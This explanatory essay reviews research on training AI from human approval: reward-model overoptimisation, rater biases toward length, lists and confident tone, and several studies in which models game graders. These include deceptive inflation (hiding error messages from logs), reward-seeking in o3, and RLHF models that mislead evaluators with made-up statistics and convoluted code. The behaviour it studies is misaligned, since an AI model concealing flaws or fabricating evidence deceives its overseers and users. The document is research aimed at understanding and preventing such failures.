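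If the order is random, a program that relies on position has to store the answers, at about one bit per statement. By the same arithmetic, after a few hundred statements its list is longer than the 300-bit procedure, so the weight shifts to the procedure and the task becomes easier to learn. Occasional exceptions to the alternation have the same effect more slowly, because the position rule has to store each exception.

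Nobody can build this predictor, because no program can compute its estimates exactly. A real learner has limited time and data, so it might pick up a rough version of the grader's taste long before it learns much mathematics, or never find a subtle habit at all. Predicting well also differs from acting well, and Hutter showed that no equally simple bound exists for the reward an agent would lose by relying on the predictor. The theorem therefore indicates what the evidence will favor in the long run, but it is a poor guide to what a particular neural network will learn first.

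### Separating a grader's aims from the grader's mistakes

A learner with an accurate model of the grader might try to correct for the grader's mistakes and serve what the grader actually wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) showed that it can't do this from behaviour alone. The paper models a person as a reward function R, which scores each action by how much the person wants it, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, such as one that ignores R and always produces π.

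Several accounts of the invented grader fit the approval rates equally well:

- The grader wants correct proofs, and elegance sometimes hides a mistake.
- The grader wants exactly the verdicts he or she gives, and makes no mistakes.
- The grader wants nothing and gives verdicts by reflex.
- The grader wants wrong proofs and is very bad at choosing them.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last two, which most people would dismiss as absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward function together. Any such pair has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The reflex account adds almost nothing to that description, because it needs only a planner that always produces the behaviour and a reward function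 that is zero everywhere. It is therefore among the simplest accounts.

Reversing a person's wants is just as simple. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner in a sensible pair attributes the opposite aims to the person, but it leaves the behaviour the same and adds only a few bits to the description. A learner that acted on the wrong account could do great harm by the person's real standards. Drawing on an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, the paper argues that behaviour alone can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

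These results depend on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account has the code "0" and every other account is enormously long, but only if they already knew the true account. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that a sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. But if a person's brain works out verdicts by applying a decision process to a set of aims, the shortest description of the behaviour may already contain both. Even then, the version with reversed aims would be almost as short.

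People agree fairly often about when somebody else has made a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how they reason, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. A designer can also give a learner such assumptions, for instance that only correctness counts, but the evaluator's verdicts don't contain that assumption.

Developers who infer preferences often assume that people usually choose what they prefer and otherwise err at random. Reward models for language models usually rest on a version of this assumption. It fails when errors are systematic, because random errors tend to cancel out but the learner counts a repeated mistake as a preference. The invented grader makes this kind of mistake by favoring elegant proofs that are wrong.

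### What is true and what a person would believe

The same ambiguity arises if the designer asks the learner whether its work is any good. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief takes the diamond and leaves the cameras showing a picture of it. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the screens would think it was safe.

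The designers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the system knows, and reward it when its answers match those of human labellers. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the relevant fact in the system's internal model and reports it. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the cameras and reports that. The two give the same answers whenever people judge the situation correctly.

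If the reporter answers 1,000 questions and the labellers are wrong about 30, the direct translator scores 970 and the human simulator scores 1,000. Removing the 30 mislabelled questions leaves both with 970, so the reward still doesn't favour answering truthfully. Better-informed labellers make fewer mistakes, but a human simulator can simulate them too. In the prover example, a reporter asked whether a proof is sound could look for gaps or predict whether the grader would notice any.

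Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked whether a training method can guarantee an honest reporter. They considered the worst case, rejecting a proposed method if they could describe a plausible way for it to fail. They did not show that training usually produces a human simulator. Which reporter it produces depends partly on which is easier to learn. If the system already represents "the diamond is in the vault" in a form close to the human idea, direct translation could require little more than reading off a value, while simulating a person requires modelling what that person sees and how they reason. But if the system represents the world in unfamiliar terms and already has a good model of people, simulation may be easier.

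*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers penalising reporters for being complex or slow, in the hope that simulating a person would be penalised more than translating. But it also describes cases in which the penalty favours the human simulator. A large and unfamiliar internal model might take longer to translate than a person's reasoning would take to imitate. The labellers' mistakes, by contrast, always favour the human simulator, as long as it simulates the labellers accurately.

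### Graders who see only part of the work

Leon Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a reward-maximising policy does when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. They assume that the person forms a belief about the rest and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. A policy's average rating is then its true value, plus the amount by which the person overestimates it, minus the amount by which the person underestimates it:

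rating = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Suppose a policy gets the best possible rating but has a lower true value than another policy. The evaluator's overestimate must then be larger for the first policy, or the underestimate must be smaller. In what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, a policy gets a higher rating by increasing the overestimate. In what they call overjustification, a policy gives up true value to reduce the underestimate. In one of their examples of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs software and hides the error messages from the log that the user reads.

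A made-up example with the prover shows both effects. The grader reads a short summary of each proof and believes a proof with no admitted gap has a 90% chance of being right. To the designer, a correct proof is worth 1, a proof with an admitted gap is worth 0.2 because the admission saves time, and a proof with a hidden gap is worth nothing. The candid prover gets 70% of proofs right and admits the gaps in the rest. The concealing prover is right just as often but hides its gaps. The thorough prover admits its gaps and explains its correct proofs so fully that the grader becomes certain of them, but because of the extra work it gets only 65% of proofs right.

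| Prover | True value | Overestimate | Underestimate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.76 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Concealing | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Thorough | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |

The candid prover is the most valuable but gets the lowest rating. The concealing prover gets a higher rating through inflation and the thorough prover through overjustification, though neither has to intend to mislead.

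The example assumes that the grader never learns. A grader who discovered that the concealing prover hides its gaps would lower the 90% estimate to 70%, and that prover's rating would fall to 0.70. If the grader also came to trust the candid prover fully, the candid prover's rating would rise to 0.76, making it the higher of the two. A person who sometimes checks finished proofs can make this adjustment, but a reward model fitted to old ratings would need new data.

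Lang and colleagues also asked whether a designer could fix the problem by modelling what the person saw and believed. An accurate model of those beliefs sometimes lets the designer recover the true values from the ratings, but in other cases different values would produce exactly the same ratings, so the designer still can't tell which are the true ones. For example, if a grader reads only summaries, and a correct proof and a faulty one always have the same summary, no analysis of the ratings can distinguish the two proofs.

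### More selection can reverse the gains

Selecting for approval often improves the work at first. In the approval table, both kinds of correct proof are approved more often than either kind of wrong proof. If policy A writes ten drafts and submits the one most likely to be approved, it submits a wrong proof only when all ten are wrong, which happens once in 1,024 attempts.

Now suppose that one draft in a thousand contains a wrong argument so polished that the grader approves it 98% of the time. With ten drafts to choose from, such a draft rarely appears, and about 99% of submissions are correct. With 1,000 drafts, one usually appears and is submitted, so only about 37% are correct. With 5,000 drafts, fewer than 1% are. Approval rises throughout, because choosing from more drafts makes it more likely to find the rare ones that the grader most overrates.

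Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its judgments. Then they optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell.

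The gold score followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point, the improvement in the gold score was roughly

- d(α − βd) when the system picked the best of n answers
- d(α − β ln d) when they used reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depended on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gain of 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more training data improved results and reduced overoptimisation. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

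Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the outcome of optimising a proxy depends on how often it makes extreme errors. If these errors are common enough, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward while staying close to its starting point and without improving the work. Stronger optimisation can keep improving the work if the errors are rare and unrelated to true quality. The reward models they tested appeared to have few extreme errors.

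Gao and colleagues' curves show a policy exploiting the difference between a reward model and the evaluator it imitates. They do not show how far a person's approval departs from the task, because the gold model was correct by definition. A reward model that copied the invented grader perfectly would leave no such difference to exploit, but it would still approve 60% of wrong elegant proofs.

### Why varied training can favour seeking reward

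A prover that has learned to favour elegance for one grader may do badly with a grader who prefers detail. Training with many graders should weaken this habit, because elegance no longer reliably earns reward. The same training could strengthen the more general strategy of working out what each grader rewards and providing it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When those beliefs are accurate, a reward-seeker earns high reward and training cannot penalise its strategy. Adding more tasks therefore may not remove that strategy.

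Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce reward-seekers. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, distinguishes a system that gets a lot of reward from one that would reliably choose reward over the task if it couldn't have both. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, which may be writing short proofs or checking each step. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that reward-seeking is still a plausible result because it is a simple goal that leads directly to the behaviour that training rewards. The same reasoning makes several related goals plausible too.

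The essay *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore when reward-seeking would win. The model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait with frequency p spreads at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) times its advantage. A trait found in half of attempts therefore spreads about 25 times as fast as one with the same advantage found in 1% of them. A useful but rare strategy can lose if the alternatives improve before it becomes common.

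In the toy model, the learner makes each attempt at a task either by reasoning about the reward (reward-seeking) or by using a skill specific to that task. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score. On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it starts ahead and the specific skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win without a head start if it improves much faster.

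Training on many tasks shifts the balance toward reward-seeking. If a developer spreads 10,000 training updates over 100 tasks, each task-specific skill gets only 100 updates, while a strategy that works on every task can benefit from all 10,000. In the simulations, the number of tasks needed for reward-seeking to dominate approximately followed a power law: each tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking was at the start multiplied that number by a roughly constant factor.

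This result assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also leaves out ways the two approaches could help each other. One reader objected that it ignores the effort reward-seeking takes. If a prover has to understand the mathematics anyway to satisfy the grader, the extra reasoning about the grader may not be worth it. Another pointed out that arithmetic is also useful on many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour general skills of every kind, including the habit of checking a proof for gaps. It should favour working out the grader's preferences over doing the mathematics only if that brings more reward for the effort.

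Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, puts such arguments in measurable terms. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. These measurements could help test the toy model's hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A developer would still have to find out whether the trait that spread was reward-seeking or a general ability to do the work.

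The evidence from trained models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a training run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach some copies of each version that the grader rewarded honesty, and others that it rewarded finishing the task. They then put the copies in a situation where finishing the task meant breaking a promise. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when taught that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when taught that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training on average across 14 coding evaluations.

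vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It did not appear. The two models had different training, and neither experiment varied the range of tasks while holding everything else fixed, so the results do not settle whether variety was responsible for the change in o3.

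## Which patterns in people's judgments have learners picked up?

The invented grader has one habit, favoring elegance. Researchers have measured the habits of real people who reward an agent as they watch it, write examples for a dataset, or choose between two answers. Learners have picked up habits from all three groups, some peculiar to one person and others shared by nearly everyone.

### People who train by reward

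*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes how 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen, pick things up, put them down and use them. Participants could not give it instructions, only a reward between −1 and 1, which they sent by dragging the mouse. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. The researchers paid them between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could do alone after training. All but one participant succeeded in teaching it the task.

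Sophie's learning algorithm treated every reward as feedback on what had just happened, but people also used rewards to hint at what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which made sense only as a suggestion to pick it up. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used.

People also preferred praise to punishment. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so Sophie's progress doesn't explain the preference. Some said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people stopped giving negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them.

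Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same bias toward positive reward in earlier experiments where people trained programs to play Tetris or rock a simulated car up a hill. Of 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more positive reward than negative.

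### Why a praise loop pays

Suppose a robot is five steps from a goal. Its trainer gives one point for each step towards the goal, nothing for a step away, and ten points instead of one for the step that reaches it, which ends the session. Walking straight there earns 14 points. Stepping forward and back repeatedly earns one point every two steps, so the robot's total passes 14 on the 29th step. Each reward is reasonable as a comment on a single step, but together they let the robot earn more by never finishing.

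Whether the robot prefers the loop depends on its discount factor, γ, which sets how much it values later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so the two plans are worth

- finishing: 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + 10γ⁴
- looping: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor | Value of finishing | Value of looping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | unlimited |
| 0.99 | 13.5 | 50.3 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |

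With a discount factor of 0.99, the trainer would have to give more than 48 points for reaching the goal to make finishing the better plan. With a factor of 0, the robot considers only its next reward, so it always takes the step that earns a point instead of stepping back, and it reaches the goal.

Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. They fitted reward models to the feedback of 19 people who had trained the hill-climbing car, then trained new agents on those models with various discount factors. The agents performed as badly as possible on all 19 models with a factor of 1, and on 18 with a factor of 0.99. On every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward with a factor of 1 than with 0, but did worse at the task.

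The 19 people had originally trained an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they might have rewarded a more far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore recruited new trainers online to guide a simulated robot through a maze of 30 squares, using a different discount factor for each group. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Trainers adapted, and most of those with factors of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than praise. But 35 of the 42 resulting reward models still contained at least one loop with a positive total, including half of those from people who had mostly punished the robot. A trainer can see that something is wrong when the robot goes in circles, but may still find it hard to prevent every possible loop from having a positive total.

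The loops did much less harm in another experiment, where the robot went back to the start after each success and could keep earning praise. Success rates were similar for every discount factor below 1, and the far-sighted agents had learned more about where the goal was. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successful agents with a factor of 0.99 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 with a factor of 0.9 and none with lower factors. Letting the rewards continue worked less well for agents that mostly updated their estimates for nearby squares. Praise made the squares they had already visited look valuable, so they tended to stay close by.

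The prover's grader could create a similar loop by awarding a point for every promising lemma. If the session ended when the proof was finished, the prover could earn more points by proving minor lemmas indefinitely than by finishing the proof.

### Models that recognised the annotator

The people who write a dataset's examples have habits too. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets in which a few annotators had written most of the examples. Two, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, contain multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. In the third, MNLI, annotators read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

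Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a leading language model at the time, on each dataset twice. The second time, they labeled each example with a code for the person who had written it.

| Dataset | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. The code contains no information about science or logic, so it can help only if annotators differ in habits that hint at the answer. For example, if one annotator tended to make the correct option the longest, a model with the code could learn to choose the longest option on that person's questions and ignore length on everyone else's.

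A model may not need the code, because it can sometimes identify the writer from the wording. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise the five most prolific annotators in each dataset from their text. They measured success by the F1 score, which is 1 when the model attributes all of a person's examples, and nobody else's, to that person. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for CommonsenseQA but were below 0.5 for MNLI.

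They then tested the model on examples from annotators it had not seen in training. They held out five groups of five annotators from each dataset and compared the model's accuracy on each group with its accuracy on random sets of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. On CommonsenseQA, it was lower for two groups, by up to 10 points, and the results varied widely between runs. On MNLI, it was lower for three groups, by at most 5 points.

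Geva and colleagues tested whether models did badly on unfamiliar annotators' questions only because those questions were harder. For each of the most prolific annotators, they first kept all of that person's examples out of training, then moved between 10% and 30% of them in, removing other examples to keep the training set the same size. If difficulty were the only cause, this should have made little difference. But accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had been doing badly partly because it hadn't learned the writer's patterns. On MNLI accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because that dataset is far larger and its examples are spread more evenly across annotators. The test can't separate the effect of a person's wording from that of their favourite topics, but both are patterns in that person's writing.

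BERT learned from labelled answers and was not rewarded for pleasing the annotators, but its score on familiar writers still overstated its ability at the task. The prover's approval rate similarly overstates its ability when it has learned the order in which one person sets problems.

### Long, formatted and confident answers

Language models tend to write longer answers after RLHF, and researchers at first largely dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues showed in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that length accounted for much of the apparent improvement from RLHF. They trained models on three sets of preferences: people's choices between answers to general questions (the WebGPT dataset), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and computer-generated preferences about dialogue. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words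 or pieces of words).

To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of about equal length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on the dialogue dataset and 53% on the technical one. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after standard training.

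The judges may themselves have favoured long answers, but length alone doesn't explain their choices. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original model, it won only 48% of the time, though these answers were longer on average than those from the model trained for length. Training also penalised that model for straying far from the original, which may have led it to add description instead of repeating itself.

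The people who compared the WebGPT answers favoured length only slightly, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time, but the reward model favoured it strongly, with a correlation of 0.72 between its scores and length. The model learned little from most of the examples, and its most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, usually favoured the longer answer.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also finds that people have a consistent but modest bias towards longer answers, and that length, sentiment and politeness each have limited influence on their own. Formatting seems to matter more. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset widely used to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

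Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for such patterns without choosing them in advance. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how it affected people's choices between answers of equal length. Headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points on LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance by 14 points among the annotators of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Giving a definitive answer raised the chance by 8 points on Reddit.

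Raters do not always prefer confident answers. In PRISM, a dataset that includes many conversations about values, they marked answers down by 8 points for asserting a definite opinion instead of staying neutral. Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their figures measure what people liked but not whether it misled them about the facts.

### When the pattern tracks quality

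These features often have some value, as brevity does in a proof, because longer answers tend to contain more information and people who know a subject often write about it confidently. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that long, confident or emoji-filled answers may win even when their information is no better. It adds that this effect is hard to separate from users' real preferences.

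Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers, exaggerating one of five features at a time, such as length, lists, jargon or vagueness, while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. People on the whole slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, while a strong reward model tended to score them higher. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. Lists were an exception, since people preferred them about as often as the reward models did.

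These results suggest that people often choose longer answers because they usually contain more information, and that reward models learn to give higher scores for length itself. But because the rewriting mostly added redundant phrases, it shows only that people don't reward padding, not that they correctly judge how much a longer, more informative answer is worth.

School mathematics offers a cleaner test of whether reward models favour long answers, because a correct answer can be short or long. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the length of answers while keeping them correct. An older reward model scored wordy answers higher, but some of the best recent ones penalised them. A policy that had learned to pad its answers for the older model would therefore lose reward under those newer ones.

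Another approach is to look for cases where style and preference conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected comparisons from LMArena in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will get these comparisons wrong. The collection shows that people sometimes prefer the shorter answer, but it can't show how often, because it leaves out every pair in which the longer answer won.

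The evidence that people are misled is strongest for confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error and used their own judgments as the ground truth, though these were not entirely impartial. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

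Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it. This correlation is harder to interpret than the comparison of error counts, because good answers may sound more assertive or assertive answers may seem better. The comparison shows that people make more mistakes about the facts when the tone is confident.

Tone can also help a reader judge whether a statement is right. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people working with an AI system accepted 59% of its wrong statements when it did not hedge them, and 34% when the researchers made it hedge exactly those statements. But when the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct statements, and the change in acceptance was not statistically significant. It is sensible to trust a confident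 tone when the speaker's confidence matches their reliability, but this trust becomes a weakness when a learner is rewarded for sounding confident whether or not it is right.

The patterns also overlap, which makes it hard to isolate any one of them. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which researchers subtracted points for length while training a small language model. The answers got shorter as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

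### One person's habits and everyone's

Replacing the grader can expose what a prover has learned about one person, but not a cue that nearly everyone gives, like those the horse Clever Hans picked up from his questioners. Suppose the first grader approves 80% of a prover's proofs and a second approves 70%, while a careful check finds that only 50% are correct. Replacing the grader reveals 10 points of the 30-point gap, and the other 20 come from mistakes that both graders make.

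Asking more people doesn't remove a shared habit either. A majority vote tends to cancel one person's quirks but can strengthen a tendency that everyone has. If three raters decide independently and each has a 65.5% chance of choosing the answer with a list, the majority will choose it about 72.5% of the time.

Some habits of judgment are specific to individuals. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their decisions. One chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another most often saw a contradiction. Their explanations also differed in length and in how often they used negation or quotation. Movva and colleagues found that they could predict people's choices better by learning from a few examples how much each person cared about particular features.

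Other differences between people may be noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same person gave on similar prompts. The typical PRISM annotator's scores were at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. Similar prompts may deserve different scores, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested consistency more directly by having ten people judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had originally thought it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had thought it slightly better. A learner can't exploit a choice that the person wouldn't repeat, but it can still pick up a slight preference that shows across thousands of choices.

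Raters in the same group share many habits of judgment. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users liked informal language and jokes, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. LMArena users strongly disliked refusals, whereas HH-RLHF annotators marked down answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. The datasets contain different questions and answers, which may explain some of the difference. Still, if a model had learned to joke for approval, replacing one Reddit user with another would probably not reveal it, but bringing in a paid annotator might.

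Replacing one trainer with another would reveal even less about the trainers' bias towards praise, since 45 of the 46 trainers shared it. Knox and Stone could see the harm the bias did because they also counted how often the agent reached the goal.

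## Does training on human approval make models more correct or more convincing?

Training on human approval can make models more correct and more convincing. Human feedback has improved the performance of robots and language models on independent measures, but it has also taught some of them to make failures look like successes. The outcome depends largely on how well the person or reward model giving approval distinguishes good work from bad.

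### A hand in front of the camera

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips. Contractors read one or two sentences about a task, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and the average comparison took three to five seconds. The system trained its policy by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and sent the contractors new clips as the policy changed.

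OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a gripper that placed itself between an object and the camera. The evaluators saw a flat picture, in which a gripper in front of an object can look like it is around it, and they had few clues to the distance between the two. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

Krakovna and colleagues say this robot learned to fool its evaluator, but it didn't need any concept of a person or a camera. Positions that hid the gap looked like success, so training made them more common. The reward model included a 10% chance that a contractor had chosen at random, to allow for human error. This accounts for careless clicks, but not for misjudged depth, where people looking at the same picture will tend to make the same mistake.

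The same project produced some of the clearest evidence that human feedback can teach a task. In one set of experiments, Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward, such as the score in an Atari game, from the agents and used it only to measure progress. The agents learned most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback. On some tasks they did better than agents trained on the true reward, possibly because people also rewarded useful steps along the way.

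A simulated robot also learned to do a backflip from about 900 pieces of feedback, given in less than an hour. Nobody had a ready-made score for backflips, but anyone can see in a short clip whether a robot has turned over in the air, which is easier than seeing whether a hand is touching a ball.

### Approval and correctness before and after training

Language models produce work that is harder to judge at a glance. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how RLHF affected human approval and correctness on two tasks with known answers.

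The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The ground truth came from three to five people who had answered without a time limit. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34.

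Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers to questions about passages. They saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

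During training, Wen and colleagues used three substitutes for human graders:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier experiment.
- Also for questions, a general reward model predicted votes on the LMArena website, then called Chatbot Arena.
- For programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest of the supplied tests and 0 otherwise.

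The programming reward came from a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
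| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical paper, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. On programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the evaluators' error rate by 14.4. Since about as many programs were correct as before, nearly all the additional programs they approved must have been wrong. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

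The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the rise. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the rise didn't come from a few gullible people. Evaluators also tried at least as hard as before. They used their full three minutes on the questions, and on programs they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

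For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers became convincing

The models invented evidence both before and after training, but what they invented before training was often nonsensical or irrelevant. In one example about open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator agreed, citing those statistics. The trained model also quoted real fragments of a passage selectively, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

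The arguments also became more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, which made the error easy to spot. The trained model defended the same option throughout, and its faulty reasoning about causes was harder to notice.

The trained models' incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, usually three to five, and the programs often passed them all. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote, although its pass rate on the benchmark's tests was 26.8%, compared with 58.3% for the original model. The original model's program was clearly laid out, so people could find the faulty function, and it often failed their first test. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that people look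 for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

In the prover example, the equivalent would be a proof written as one long argument without separate lemmas. A grader who can't follow it might check that the theorem holds in a few small cases and then approve the proof.

Wen and colleagues call this behaviour "unintended sophistry" because they hadn't told the models to deceive anyone or trained them on examples of deception. They also tried a detector that analyses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models.

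### The story that the reward model never saw

The study soon became a standard example of RLHF going wrong. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and argued that flaws in the set-up probably caused much of the effect.

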